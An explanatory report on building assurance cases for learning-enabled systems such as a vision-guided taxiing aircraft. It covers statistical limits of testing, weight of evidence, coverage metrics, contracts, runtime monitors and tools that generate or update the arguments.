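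### How much failure-free testing can show

Even with complete runs, representative conditions and an unchanged network, the number of runs limits what a test can support. If each run fails with probability *p* and runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *np* ≈ 3 and

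*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The earlier figure of 300 runs for a limit of one in 100 comes from this formula. By the same formula, supporting the top-level claim of one in a million takes about three million failure-free runs. At one minute each, that is 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years of continuous testing. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million runs.

A thousand simulators could complete three million runs in 50 hours, but the measured claim would then be about simulated aircraft. The author would need a sideclaim that the simulator reproduces the conditions in which the real system fails. The runs might also not be independent. If they used only 2,000 distinct scenes, and the scene determined the outcome, the test would have only 2,000 independent results, and the bound would be about one in 670 instead of one in a million.

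Because of these numbers, Adelard considers "drive to safety", the strategy of relying on evidence from trials and experience, unlikely to succeed by itself. Reliability models can reduce the amount of testing needed by combining a test record with other reasons for trusting a system, but those reasons also need evidence.

The 95% confidence level means that a system failing more often than the bound would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The probability that the claim is true also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test, so it may not be 95%.

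### How well a test separates good systems from bad ones

A test is informative if a good system is much more likely to pass it than a bad one. The statistician I. J. Good turned this idea into a measure, which goes back to his codebreaking work with Alan Turing during the Second World War:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ].

Here C is the useful claim and E is the measured claim. P(E | C) and P(E | not C) are the probabilities of getting this evidence if the useful claim is true and if it is false. A positive value means the evidence supports the claim, zero means it is irrelevant, and a negative value means it counts against the claim.

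Suppose a good taxiing system always passes two tests. The first test has runs only at noon, so a bad system still passes it 30% of the time. The second includes early mornings, moving shadows and an intersecting runway, so a bad system passes it only 1% of the time. These figures are illustrative.

| | Noon test | Difficult test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a bad system passes | 30% | 1% |
| P(E \| C) / P(E \| not C) | 3.3 | 100 |
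| Good's measure (base 10) | 0.52 | 2 |
| Probability of the claim after a pass, if 50% before | 77% | 99% |
| Probability of the claim after a pass, if 10% before | 27% | 92% |

Bloomfield and Rushby show that the ratio inside the logarithm is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds of the claim, and the last two rows follow from this. They warn against looking only at the final probability, because it can be high even when the evidence adds little, if the starting probability was already high.

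Repeating the noon test provides no evidence about a fault that appears only in the early morning, because a system with that fault passes at noon every time. Four passes would multiply the odds by 3.3 four times, or by about 123, only if the results were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend diverse evidence for this reason. The best second piece of evidence is one that would still be unlikely, given the first, if the claim were false.

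Evidence that seems to confirm a claim can even count against it. Good imagined two worlds, each with a million other birds. One has 100 black ravens and no white ones, and the other has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, so seeing a black raven is evidence against the claim that all ravens are black. In the taxiing case, a log of 1,000 successful emergency stops would support the claim that the brakes work but count against the claim that the network rarely makes dangerous errors.

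P(E | not C) is hard to estimate because a claim can be false in many ways. For example, 300 failure-free runs might be offered as evidence that a system fails at most once in a million runs. A system that fails once in 100 runs would pass this test about 5% of the time, which gives a value of 1.3 for Good's measure. A system that fails once in 100,000 runs would pass 99.7% of the time, which gives a value of about 0.001. The test is good evidence against the first system and almost useless against the second, although both violate the claim. An assessor therefore has to say which bad systems the evidence should rule out. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the measure mostly to guide informal judgement, with numbers for trying out different assumptions. They do not want a numerical threshold to become a rigid criterion.

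### Neural coverage and the reach of formal verification

Developers of ordinary software can measure code coverage to show that a test set is thorough. Neuron coverage, which researchers introduced in 2017, applies this idea to neural networks by measuring the share of neurons that at least one test activates beyond a threshold. Later metrics examine the range of each neuron's output or the relationships between neurons. To use any of these metrics in an assurance case, a developer has to argue from a result such as "the tests activated most of the neurons" to a claim such as "the tests would have revealed dangerous errors".

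*LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) reports on a March 2026 meeting in Shonan, Japan. Participants in the meeting's discussion on testing agreed that existing neural coverage metrics are too weak and poorly grounded to support meaningful safety arguments. They also considered full formal verification of realistic machine-learning pipelines out of reach.

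Other recent work supports the judgement on coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower Neural Coverage (NLC), a leading metric based on how widely neuron outputs vary. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger test set is at least as thorough.

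NLC's designers proposed updating the score only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

They also object more generally that coverage, by any metric, is different from the ability to find faults. A set of unusual images with low coverage might reveal many errors when a set of ordinary images with high coverage reveals none. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), which deals with AI-driven brain stimulation, notes that neuron activations often do not correlate with meaningful conclusions about a model's outputs. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites studies that raise similar doubts about systems that make a series of decisions, as the taxiing aircraft does.

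Coverage of the inputs looks more promising. Kim and colleagues report that one such metric, which measures how well the tests cover combinations of features in the input images, correlates strongly with fault detection. The Shonan participants favoured a related idea, coverage of a symbolic world model (an explicit description of the objects and conditions around the system). For the taxiing aircraft, this could mean checking that the tests include every combination of position, light, shadow and visible markings. An assessor can compare such a list with the operating domain, which is impossible with a list of neurons. Zheng and colleagues develop the idea in their October paper, but they offer a research agenda and no experiment showing that it finds more faults. Many of them also attended the Shonan meeting, so their paper does not independently support its conclusions.

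The judgement on formal verification needs more qualification, because the number of parameters is a poor guide to what the tools can handle. The type of network and the range of inputs matter too. Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University said in a talk at the same meeting that current methods can analyse single networks with around 100 million parameters. The 2025 competition included an image classifier with 138 million, and some of its problems allowed changes to all 150,528 input values. But one set of problems used vision transformers, a newer and more complicated design, with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because its proposers had shrunk them to make verification easier. Another set, which also includes vision transformers, has networks of up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

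Researchers have also verified some complete control loops. Zheng and colleagues cite work that verified the learned controller of an automatic emergency braking system together with a model of the vehicle. For the taxiing aircraft, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* analyses the loop from camera to steering, but with greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 values. The version of the system in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* uses colour images with 230,400 values. Engineers can therefore verify small loops, but verifying a full-size camera pipeline in unrestricted conditions still looks infeasible. Zheng and colleagues recommend concentrating proofs on the parts whose correct behaviour engineers can state exactly, such as the interface between the network and the controller.

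## Building from both ends, and from coarse to fine

An author can derive sound requirements from the top-level claim and collect good evidence about the network, yet find that the evidence does not show the requirements are met. For example, the taxiing aircraft needs a limit on how many runs contain a long sequence of bad estimates, but most image tests count bad estimates one at a time. The author can avoid this problem by working down from the system's requirements and up from the available evidence until both reach the same intermediate claims. The author can also work from coarse to fine, building a short case with broad claims first and then splitting the claims where support is weakest.

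Neither phrase has a standard meaning for assurance cases. Researchers mostly use other names for these ideas, such as compositional verification, contract-based design and modular assurance. Both ideas have counterparts in other fields. In platform-based design, a method for designing electronic systems, engineers work down from the functions they need and up from the components they have, and meet at a platform that suits both. In abstraction refinement, a method of formal verification, a tool analyses a simplified model first and adds detail only where the simplification prevents a proof. These similarities do not show that writers of assurance cases borrowed from either field.

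### Meeting in the middle

The procedure has four steps:

1. Derive from a model of the system what the learned component must guarantee.
2. List what the existing evidence supports.
3. State both as claims about the same interface.
4. Close each mismatch with new evidence, a runtime monitor, a redesign or a narrower operating domain.

For the taxiing aircraft, the natural interface is the stream of estimates that the network passes to the controller. Suppose the developers have tested the network on stored images taken within two metres of the centreline, and no image shows an intersecting runway. The first three steps might then give these two claims (the test result is invented):

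The assurance case needs to show that, in dry daylight and with the aircraft anywhere on taxiway A, at most one run in 100 contains ten consecutive estimates that are wrong by more than one metre. The evidence supports the claim that 0.1% of estimates are wrong by more than one metre on stored images of taxiway A taken in dry daylight, within two metres of the centreline and away from the intersection.

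The two claims differ in several ways when written out in full, and each difference needs a remedy. A diagram could easily show the second as support for the first, because both concern errors of more than one metre on the same taxiway.

| Mismatch | Possible remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The tests count single estimates, but the requirement limits sequences | New evidence: about 300 complete runs without a dangerous sequence | The developers must repeat the runs, or justify not repeating them, after each retraining |
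| No images come from more than two metres off the centreline | Runtime monitor: stop the aircraft if a separate position sensor places it further out | More stops, and evidence that the sensor and brakes work |
| No images show the intersecting runway | Narrower operating domain: a pilot steers through the intersection | A less useful system, and a procedure for handing over control |
| The network cannot meet the limit on sequences | Redesign: make the controller tolerate longer sequences | A new analysis of the controller |

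A redesign changes what the network must guarantee, so the author has to go back to the first step. Narrowing the operating domain is often quicker, but somebody then has to keep the aircraft inside that domain.

People who write an assurance case only from the top down may set a requirement that nobody can test, such as the earlier limit of 1.7 errors in a billion frames. If they work only up from the evidence, they may end up with a claim about whatever the developers happened to measure.

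### Contracts

A contract makes the claims at an interface precise by pairing a component's guarantee with the assumptions it depends on. The taxiing aircraft might have these two contracts, which leave out probabilities for simplicity:

| Component | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Dry daylight; visible markings; aircraft on the taxiway and within 35 degrees of the line | Never ten consecutive estimates wrong by more than one metre |
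| Controller | Never ten consecutive estimates wrong by more than one metre | Aircraft stays on the taxiway and within 35 degrees of the line |

The network's guarantee satisfies the controller's assumption, and the controller's guarantee satisfies one of the network's assumptions, that the aircraft is on the taxiway. The author can avoid circular reasoning by arguing one frame at a time. The aircraft must start on the taxiway so that the network's contract applies to the first image. The resulting estimate lets the controller keep the aircraft on the taxiway for the second image, and the same reasoning applies to each later image.

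One contract refines another if any component that meets the first also meets the second in the conditions where the second applies. For example, a network that is accurate to half a metre in all daylight can replace one that is accurate to a metre in dry daylight. This helps with components that developers keep retraining. Zheng and colleagues note that engineers may not need to reverify the whole system if they can show that the updated component meets the same contracts and interface obligations.

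*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) applies contracts to the layout of an assurance case. McGeorge and Glomsrud, who work at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, say that cases for complex systems easily become cluttered and hard to maintain. They recommend writing one module of argument for each component and another for each join, to argue that one component's guarantee satisfies another's assumption. Their three-component example needs eight modules, with one for each component, one for the whole system and four for the joins.

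Dividing the argument into eight modules, which may seem excessive for a small system, lets a developer replace a component without changing the argument for the whole system, because the change affects only that component's module and its joins. Specialists can also write the module for their own component without learning the theory of contracts. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) uses the same layout. It describes each module as a bridge from "something measurable" to a guarantee that is useful to stakeholders, which is close to the step from a measured claim to a useful claim.

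### Calculating what the network must guarantee

The limit of ten bad frames in a row only illustrated what the controller might tolerate. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated such a requirement from a simplified model of the taxiing aircraft. They divided the system into M₁, the controller and the aircraft's movement, which engineers can model, and M₂, the camera and the network, which are much harder to model. The safety property P is that the aircraft stays within the earlier limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees.

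Their reasoning follows a standard rule:

⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ together imply ⟨true, M₁ ‖ M₂, P⟩.

The first term means that any system that contains M₁ and satisfies the assumption A has property P. The second means that M₂ satisfies A without further assumptions. If both are true, the combined system M₁ ‖ M₂ is safe, so the task is to find an A that makes both true.

In the simplest version of the model, the aircraft is in one of three bands (left, centre or right), and the centre band extends 2.7 metres to each side of the line. It points left, right or roughly straight, within about 12 degrees. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. Păsăreanu and colleagues first checked this model with perfect estimates and found no errors, so any remaining danger had to come from the network. They then let the estimates take any value at all and computed the assumption as follows:

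1. Build a map of every state that the controller and aircraft can reach, and mark as errors the states that break a safety limit.
2. Hide all events except those at the interface, such as the estimates.
3. Work backwards from the errors. If the aircraft can reach an error from some state before the network gives another estimate, mark that state as an error too, because the network can no longer prevent it.
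4. Combine states that the same sequence of interface events can lead to. If any state in the group is an error, treat the whole group as an error.
5. Permit any sequence that the controller and aircraft never produce, since it can do no harm, and delete the errors.

The result is the weakest assumption, which permits exactly the sequences of estimates that are certain to keep the modelled aircraft safe. When the interface includes both true positions and estimates, a network and camera satisfy this assumption if and only if the complete system is safe.

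The method can also produce simpler rules about single estimates. For example, if the aircraft is in the right band and pointing right, it must turn left immediately. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates: the correct one and two harmless errors, "right band, pointing straight" and "centre band, pointing right". The other six would take the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far. Boeing, which supplied the system, has used such rules to help work out requirements for the network.

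These rules let us compare the requirement with the evidence at the same interface. Păsăreanu and colleagues list how often a version of the network confused each band and each direction with the others on 11,108 images. The table below combines those frequencies with the rules, assuming, as in their probabilistic model, that errors in position and direction are independent.

| True state of the aircraft | Estimate is correct | Estimate is safe |
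|---|---|---|
| Right band, pointing right | 31% | 74% |
| Right band, pointing straight | 41% | 88% |
| Left band, pointing left | 31% | 97% |
| Left band, pointing straight | 22% | 99% |

If its estimates had to be correct, the network would seem to perform very badly in all four states. Under the safety rules, most of its errors on the left are harmless, and the worst problem occurs when the aircraft is on the right and pointing further right. A developer could use this result, which an average accuracy figure would not reveal, to decide which images to collect next.

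The calculation is also quick for a model of this size. With three bands, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states, the assumption has seven, and the calculation took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. With 101 bands, the model has 92,709 states, the assumption has 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds. However, increasing the number of bands from 51 to 101 multiplied the time by 28, so models with far more detail could become impractical.

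### Using the assumption as a monitor

Nobody can feasibly prove that the real camera and network always satisfy the assumption, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose using the assumption as a runtime monitor. The monitor checks each new estimate and aborts the run if the sequence of estimates is no longer permitted.

This monitor needs only the estimates, not a measurement of the aircraft's true position. In the model, the aircraft starts in the centre band pointing straight, and every command moves it predictably. The past estimates determine the past commands, which determine where the aircraft is.

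Păsăreanu and colleagues used a model checker, a program that explores the possible behaviours of a model, to confirm that the monitored system never breaks either safety limit. They also found that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks.

Their published frequencies can be used to estimate roughly how often the monitor would intervene. When the aircraft is in the centre band and pointing straight, about 29% of estimates make the controller turn right. The modelled aircraft is then in the right band and pointing right, where 26% of estimates cause an abort. The chance of an abort within the first two steps is therefore about 0.29 × 0.26, or nearly 8%. The three-band model may exaggerate the problem, because a single turn moves the aircraft a whole band. Still, a monitor that stopped the aircraft this often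 would be useless in practice, even though it would be safe.

One remedy is a more accurate network. Another is a second source of position data, such as GPS, because a monitor with more information about the system's state can sometimes permit sequences it would otherwise have to forbid.

An assurance case that relies on the monitor needs sideclaims that the real aircraft moves as the model predicts and that its starting position is known. If a crosswind pushes the aircraft sideways, the position the monitor infers from past commands will be wrong. The author must also show that aborting is safe. In the model, an abort ends the run, but a real aircraft takes time to stop and may then block a taxiway.

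### Combining proofs and tests

The method of Păsăreanu and colleagues works down from the safety property. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that works up from the evidence, combining different kinds to support a system-level contract. The user still has to write the contracts, and the team leaves for future work the task of deriving them from top-level requirements.

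For each contract, ScenicProver computes a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds, with a confidence level for the bound. A computer-checked proof gives a bound of 1. Simulated tests give a bound that depends on the number of runs and failures. The user can also assume a bound, for example on the basis of a manufacturer's specification. If two components' contracts have bounds *p*₁ and *p*₂, the bound for both together is

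*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1.

Bounds of 99% and 96% therefore combine to 95%. This formula remains valid if the components tend to fail together, unlike the earlier multiplication of failure rates for the backup and brakes.

ScenicProver multiplies the confidence levels, which requires the evidence to be independent. With two levels of 99.9%, this gives 99.8%, and the worst possible dependence would give almost the same result. Independence matters more in a large case. Ten independent pieces of evidence at 90% confidence each give a combined level of 35%, but without independence they might give no confidence at all.

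The greatest saving comes from dividing the operating conditions. Suppose engineers have proved that a system meets its contract under conditions that occur with probability *q*, and tests give a bound *p* for all other conditions. The overall bound is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*.

If *q* is 35% and *p* is 90%, the overall bound is 93.5%. In practice, ScenicProver generates random scenes and counts any scene the proof covers as a pass without simulating it. This saves time only when the tool can tell from the start of a scene whether the proof applies, as it can when the weather stays the same throughout the run.

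Vin and colleagues tried this on two simulated systems. The first is an automatic emergency brake for a car. A radar, a laser sensor and a learned camera system each estimate the distance to the car ahead, and the brake uses the middle of the three estimates. If the radar and laser are both accurate to within a given limit, the middle estimate must be too, whatever the camera reports. The sensor makers guarantee this accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough for the radar and no rain or snow blocks the laser. These conditions held in 35% of the scenes, so the tool simulated only the other 65%.

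The second system is a drone that flies beside a wall in the wind, keeping a safe distance from the wall and the ground. It combines satellite positioning with a visual system that tracks the drone's movement. Both sensors are within their rated conditions, with good satellite reception and light wind, in 53% of scenes.

| After eight hours of simulation | Emergency brake | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes that needed no simulation | 35% | 53% |
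| Lower bound with the sensor guarantees | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Lower bound without them | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Confidence in both bounds | 99.8% | 99.9% |

For the brake, 15 minutes of simulation with the guarantees gave a better bound than eight hours without them. For the drone, simulation with the guarantees took four hours to beat the eight-hour result. The remaining doubt for the drone fell from 0.39% to 0.19%, roughly in proportion to the share of scenes that still needed testing. The benefit is therefore likely to be large only if existing guarantees cover a large part of the operating domain.

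These bounds depend on the guarantees being true. ScenicProver treated the sensor makers' specifications as certain, and Vin and colleagues assumed that full braking slows the car as required at least 99% of the time. Both systems are deliberately simplified. The test results apply to the simulator, and there is no argument yet that they carry over to real vehicles. A bound of 94.59% would be far too low for a real emergency brake, since it allows a failure in about one case in 18.

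Writing the proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the brake proofs by hand, but the AI system Claude Code wrote the proofs for a similarly complex drone in a few minutes. Another program then checked the drone proofs, so any incorrect ones should be caught. People still need to judge whether the contracts are right, because proving the wrong contract doesn't help.

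The taxiing aircraft currently has no comparable guarantees, because a single network provides both estimates. Adding two conventional position sensors and using the middle value would let the developers make the same kind of argument wherever both sensors are reliable. They could then focus their tests of the network on the remaining places.

### From coarse to fine

Contracts help an author join claims, but they don't determine how much detail to put in the case. An author who begins with hundreds of small claims may spend months on parts that were never in doubt. Working from coarse to fine, the author instead starts with broad claims and adds detail where it makes the most difference.

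Suppose the developers want to extend the taxiing system beyond dry daylight. They start with one broad claim, that the aircraft stays on the taxiway in all the weather it will operate in. The assessor finds the evidence for this claim hard to judge as a whole, so they divide the claim by conditions. The figures below are invented.

| Conditions | Share of operation | Confidence | Share × confidence | Shortfall |
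|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 80% | 0.99 | 0.792 | 0.008 |
| Glare | 15% | 0.90 | 0.135 | 0.015 |
| Wet night | 5% | 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.957 | 0.043 |

Wet nights make up only a twentieth of operation but nearly half the shortfall (0.020 out of 0.043), so the developers should look there next. Raising the confidence for wet nights from 0.60 to 0.90 would add 0.015. Even perfect evidence for clear weather would add only 0.008, though more tests in clear weather would probably be the easiest to arrange.

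The developers can divide wet nights again. Perhaps four-fifths of these runs are on lit taxiways, where confidence is 0.70, and the rest are on unlit ones, where it is 0.20. The average is still 0.60, since splitting a claim adds no evidence. But the developers now know that unlit taxiways on wet nights account for 0.008 of the shortfall, as much as all clear weather, though they make up only 1% of operation. They could exclude those runs from the operating domain, which would raise the total to about 0.965, or install lights. They can stop splitting when a further split would not change any such decision.

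The total is only the confidence that the claim holds in the conditions of a randomly chosen run. If the assessor needs the claim to hold in all three conditions, confidence cannot exceed 0.60, the confidence in the claim for wet nights. Rare conditions can also have worse consequences. If rescue takes longer at night, for example, wet nights deserve more attention than their share of the shortfall suggests.

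An author can check a split before collecting evidence for its parts. Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, consider a case supported if the smaller claims at each step together imply the larger one and every piece of evidence is adequate for its claim. In one example, they split the claim that one event always precedes another into two smaller claims, that the first event precedes a third and that the third precedes the second. For the taxiing aircraft, if the self-test finishes before the network sends its first estimate, and the network sends that estimate before the aircraft moves, then the self-test finishes before the aircraft moves. This inference is valid even while both smaller claims lack evidence.

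The same approach can help with models. If the models take too long to calculate, Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping several estimates into one value, based on how the controller uses them. They also mention incremental techniques that refine the set of interface events. For example, a developer could start with three bands of estimates and divide only the outer ones, where a small error is more likely to matter.

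### Searching with a library of refinements

Software can also choose how to split the claims. *Hierarchical Contract-Based Synthesis for Assurance Cases* (Wang, Daw and colleagues, 2022) uses hierarchical contract nets to do this. A contract net is a group of connected contracts. In a hierarchical one, a net of more detailed contracts can replace a single contract, and those contracts can in turn be replaced by more detailed nets.

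The software searches a library of refinements, each recording that a particular net refines a particular contract. For example, one entry might be that the contract "the aircraft stays on the taxiway" can be met by a network contract, a controller contract and a braking contract with certain assumptions. Other entries would give ways to support each of those three contracts. The software combines entries until it has a complete case.

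To see why this reduces the search, suppose a claim needs four supporting claims and each of these has ten candidate arguments. Comparing every complete case would mean examining 10⁴, or 10,000, combinations. If each argument only has to meet the contract for its own claim, the software can examine the candidates for each claim separately, which makes 40. It can also reject an unsuitable high-level split before examining the thousands of detailed cases that might follow from it. (These numbers are illustrative.)

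Wang and colleagues conclude that a hierarchy can make the search more manageable, and that the library carries experts' knowledge into the generated cases. The library can also carry experts' mistakes. If an entry omits an assumption, every case that uses the entry will have the same gap. Searching each branch separately works only if the contracts include everything that connects the branches. For example, two arguments might each be acceptable alone but rely on the same faulty simulator. Other tools generate cases from system models or with language models, and checking their output is also a problem.

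### Ends that meet only in wording

The network team may guarantee a "cross-track error within one metre" and the controller team may assume it in exactly the same words, while the two teams mean different quantities. One might measure from the camera on the right wing and the other from the nose wheel. They might also use opposite signs for positions to the left, in which case the controller would steer an aircraft that had drifted left even further left.

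Timing can cause a similar mismatch. If each estimate reaches the controller 0.3 seconds after the camera takes the picture, an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second has travelled another 1.5 metres. The estimate was accurate for the moment of the picture, but the controller needs the current position.

Zheng and colleagues therefore want interface specifications to cover units, coordinate systems, timing, uncertainty and the treatment of unknown values, as well as data format. They point out that an error in converting the network's output can leave the format correct and still invalidate everything that follows. For the taxiing aircraft, the author could test the join by placing the aircraft at surveyed positions and comparing the network's output with the controller's input. This evidence could sensibly go in the separate module that McGeorge and Glomsrud recommend for each join.

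### Splits that hide interactions

A wet taxiway under a low sun fits none of the weather categories above, even though their shares add up to 100%. The reflections might be much worse than glare on a dry surface, and the aircraft might also steer less well. Separate evidence about glare and about rain would not cover the combination.

Splitting by component can hide interactions too. Suppose the team tested the network in dry daylight at up to 5 metres per second, and analysed the controller on wet and dry surfaces at up to 3. Together, these results support a claim only where their conditions overlap, in dry daylight at up to 3 metres per second. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering the conditions under which each piece is valid, and against ignoring dependence and common causes of failure.

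Checking the logic as Murphy and colleagues do would catch this error if the claims included their conditions, but it would not catch an interaction missing from every claim. Some tests of the complete system are therefore still necessary even after every component has met its contract. The most informative ones combine conditions that the case covers separately.

### Assumptions that nobody checks

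ScenicProver follows the usual definition, under which a component satisfies its contract whenever the contract's assumptions are false. On a foggy night, for example, the taxiing network would satisfy a contract that assumes dry daylight, whatever it reported. A developer can thus make a contract easier to satisfy by adding assumptions, but someone must then make sure that those assumptions hold. If nobody has that job, the assurance case has a gap that no test of the network will reveal.

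*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) proposes tracking such conditions by recording each one with its supporting evidence and one of four kinds of support. The table gives examples of these kinds for the taxiing aircraft.

| Kind of support | Example |
|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | The controller stays within its limits if the estimates do |
| Data | The test images represent the light and markings on taxiway A |
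| A decision by someone with authority | The airport will close taxiway A to the system at night |
| Engineering judgement, supported by reviews or tests | The simulator reproduces the aircraft's steering |

The paper counts only a proved condition as discharged. The other three can be well supported and still be false. For example, an airport's decision to close a taxiway shows that somebody had the authority to close it, but an assessor would still want to know how information about the closure reaches the aircraft.

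Some assumptions can be checked during operation, but Zheng and colleagues note that others depend on future events or on physical conditions that the system cannot observe. The taxiing aircraft can measure how bright it is outside, but it cannot easily detect that the centreline has worn away, because a network that has never seen worn paint may still return a plausible position. The assumption that the markings are visible therefore requires a person to inspect the taxiway on a schedule, and a rule that suspends the system if an inspection is late.

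## Generating the argument from models and with language models

Rechecking the taxiing aircraft's whole assurance case by hand after every change is slow, so researchers have built tools that generate parts of the argument from engineering artifacts and update them when the artifacts change. Language models can also write an argument from the top-level claim alone, which makes them easy to use but also likely to produce an argument unsupported by evidence.

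### Deriving the argument from a design model

*Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that works from an architecture model, a machine-readable description of a system's hardware, software and the connections between them. The user writes general claims about components, with rules for supporting them. The tool applies the rules to every relevant component in the model, and the resulting proof becomes the argument.

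They used Resolute on a small drone to show that the motor controller acts only on commands from the ground station, which arrive encrypted. Two rules do much of the work:

- A component receives only decrypted messages if every connection into it carries either sensor data or messages that passed through the decryption component.
- A connection carries only decrypted messages if nothing can alter its data and its source is either the decryption component or a component that itself receives only decrypted messages.

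The tool starts at the motor controller and follows the connections backwards. In one version of the model, a safety controller could bypass decryption and send messages directly, so the same rules produced a failed case with the failed claims marked. A similar rule for the taxiing aircraft might be that the steering gear accepts only commands the runtime monitor has checked. If a developer later connected the controller straight to the steering gear, the next analysis would mark the claim as failed.

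Few rules had to change when the team moved from a simplified drone model to the real one, which had seven times as many software components. But users can write any rule, and Gacek and colleagues rely on expert reviewers to decide whether the rules are valid. The second rule above, for instance, is sound only if components never generate commands of their own. A buggy component could receive only decrypted messages and still send a wrong one.

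Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation*, most of whom worked at Vanderbilt University, start from a store of evidence as well as design models. Their example is emergency braking on a remote-control car that follows another car. The store holds 14 claims about parts of the car, such as the range at which its laser scanner measures distance, each with a type of evidence and a list of assumptions. The generator repeats three operations:

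1. **Seal:** look in the store for evidence that directly supports a claim, and stop there if it is sufficient.
2. **Expand:** otherwise, use the design models to find what the function depends on, and make a claim about each of those parts.
3. **Link:** reuse evidence already found for the same claim elsewhere in the case.

For example, emergency braking depends on detecting the other car, measuring its distance and sending a braking command. The distance measurement depends on the laser scanner, for which the store has test results. If the generator can neither support a claim nor split it further, it labels the claim "orphaned" and the case remains incomplete, which usefully keeps the gap visible.

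Much of the automation was only planned in 2020. People had to write the top-level claim and connect each piece of evidence to a component, and the published example shows how mistakes at this stage can spread. The measured distance *d*ₜ should stay above a safe minimum *d*ₘᵢₙ, but the formula for the top-level claim contains *d*ₘᵢₙ ≥ *d*ₜ, which is true when the car is too close. The example also uses "or" to join two situations, one with the leading car parked and one with it moving, so evidence for either would be enough, although Ramakrishna and colleagues want evidence for both.

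Even with correct formulas, the argument would still have a gap, because none of the 14 claims gives a stopping distance. Splitting a claim along the design model can show that every part involved in braking works, but not that the car stops in time.

### Updating the evidence after a change

Some tools also produce or recheck evidence when something changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) builds a case for a self-parking car using the Evidential Tool Bus, a framework that runs testing and verification tools in the order the argument requires. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) presents a method and a supporting tool, and applies them to an autonomous underwater vehicle. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025)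 connects a case for a nuclear inspection robot to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities.

| Tool | What starts an update | What the tool then does |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential Tool Bus | A change to an input, such as the requirements or a component | Repeats the steps that use the input directly, and repeats later steps only if an artifact they depend on has changed |
| ACCESS | A user's request, or a timer | Rechecks the cited artifacts and marks failures, but leaves the argument as it is |
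| PRISM plug-in | Someone saves the file of properties to verify | Runs the model checker again and rewrites the argument |

The selective approach of the Evidential Tool Bus could save a lot of time. In the parking example, the tool always repeats four steps when the written requirements change, including the one that turns requirements into formal specifications. If the resulting specifications are unchanged, it can skip the steps for planning, steering and perception.

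A user still has to write and validate the sequence of steps by hand. Sorokin and colleagues show only one connected tool, OpenSBT, which searches simulations for situations where the car fails. It outputs a list of failing tests and recordings of them. The published code adds the corresponding claim to the case once OpenSBT has returned these files, without checking whether they contain any failures. A list of failures could therefore count as support for the claim that the whole system is safe. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether individual claims are valid.

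ACCESS avoids this particular problem by letting the author attach a pass rule to each artifact. One rule reads a spreadsheet of possible electronic faults in the underwater vehicle's proximity sensor and calculates

1 − (rate of dangerous faults that no safety mechanism catches) / (total failure rate of safety-related parts).

The result must exceed 90%. In the part of the spreadsheet that Wei and colleagues publish, it is 1 − 8.5/129, or 93.4%. If the memory's error correction caught 90% of faults instead of 99%, the 8.5 would rise to 17.5 and the result would fall to 86.4%, so the next check would mark the evidence as failed. A rule for the taxiing aircraft could require that the build number in the test report match the installed network's, and that the error rate be below the limit.

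Wei and colleagues also measured how much time the ACCESS tool saves. Three engineers each worked on the same power supply unit, one with text documents, one with general modelling tools and one with ACCESS. They took 505, 262 and 87 minutes respectively, but the engineer using text documents could not do the last two steps, which concern checks during operation. Without those steps, the other two engineers took 185 and 83 minutes.

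The comparison had only one engineer per method, so differences between the engineers could explain part of the result. The third engineer spent only one minute on the step that includes modelling and verifying the unit's behaviour, so much of the preparation was probably finished before the timing began.

The PRISM plug-in is the most automatic of the three, but it covers the least. It creates one claim for each property and attaches the formula and the model checker's result. As Abeywickrama and colleagues describe it, the plug-in monitors the properties file, so a change to the robot's model alone would not trigger an update. They link results from a second verification tool by hand and leave learned components to future work.

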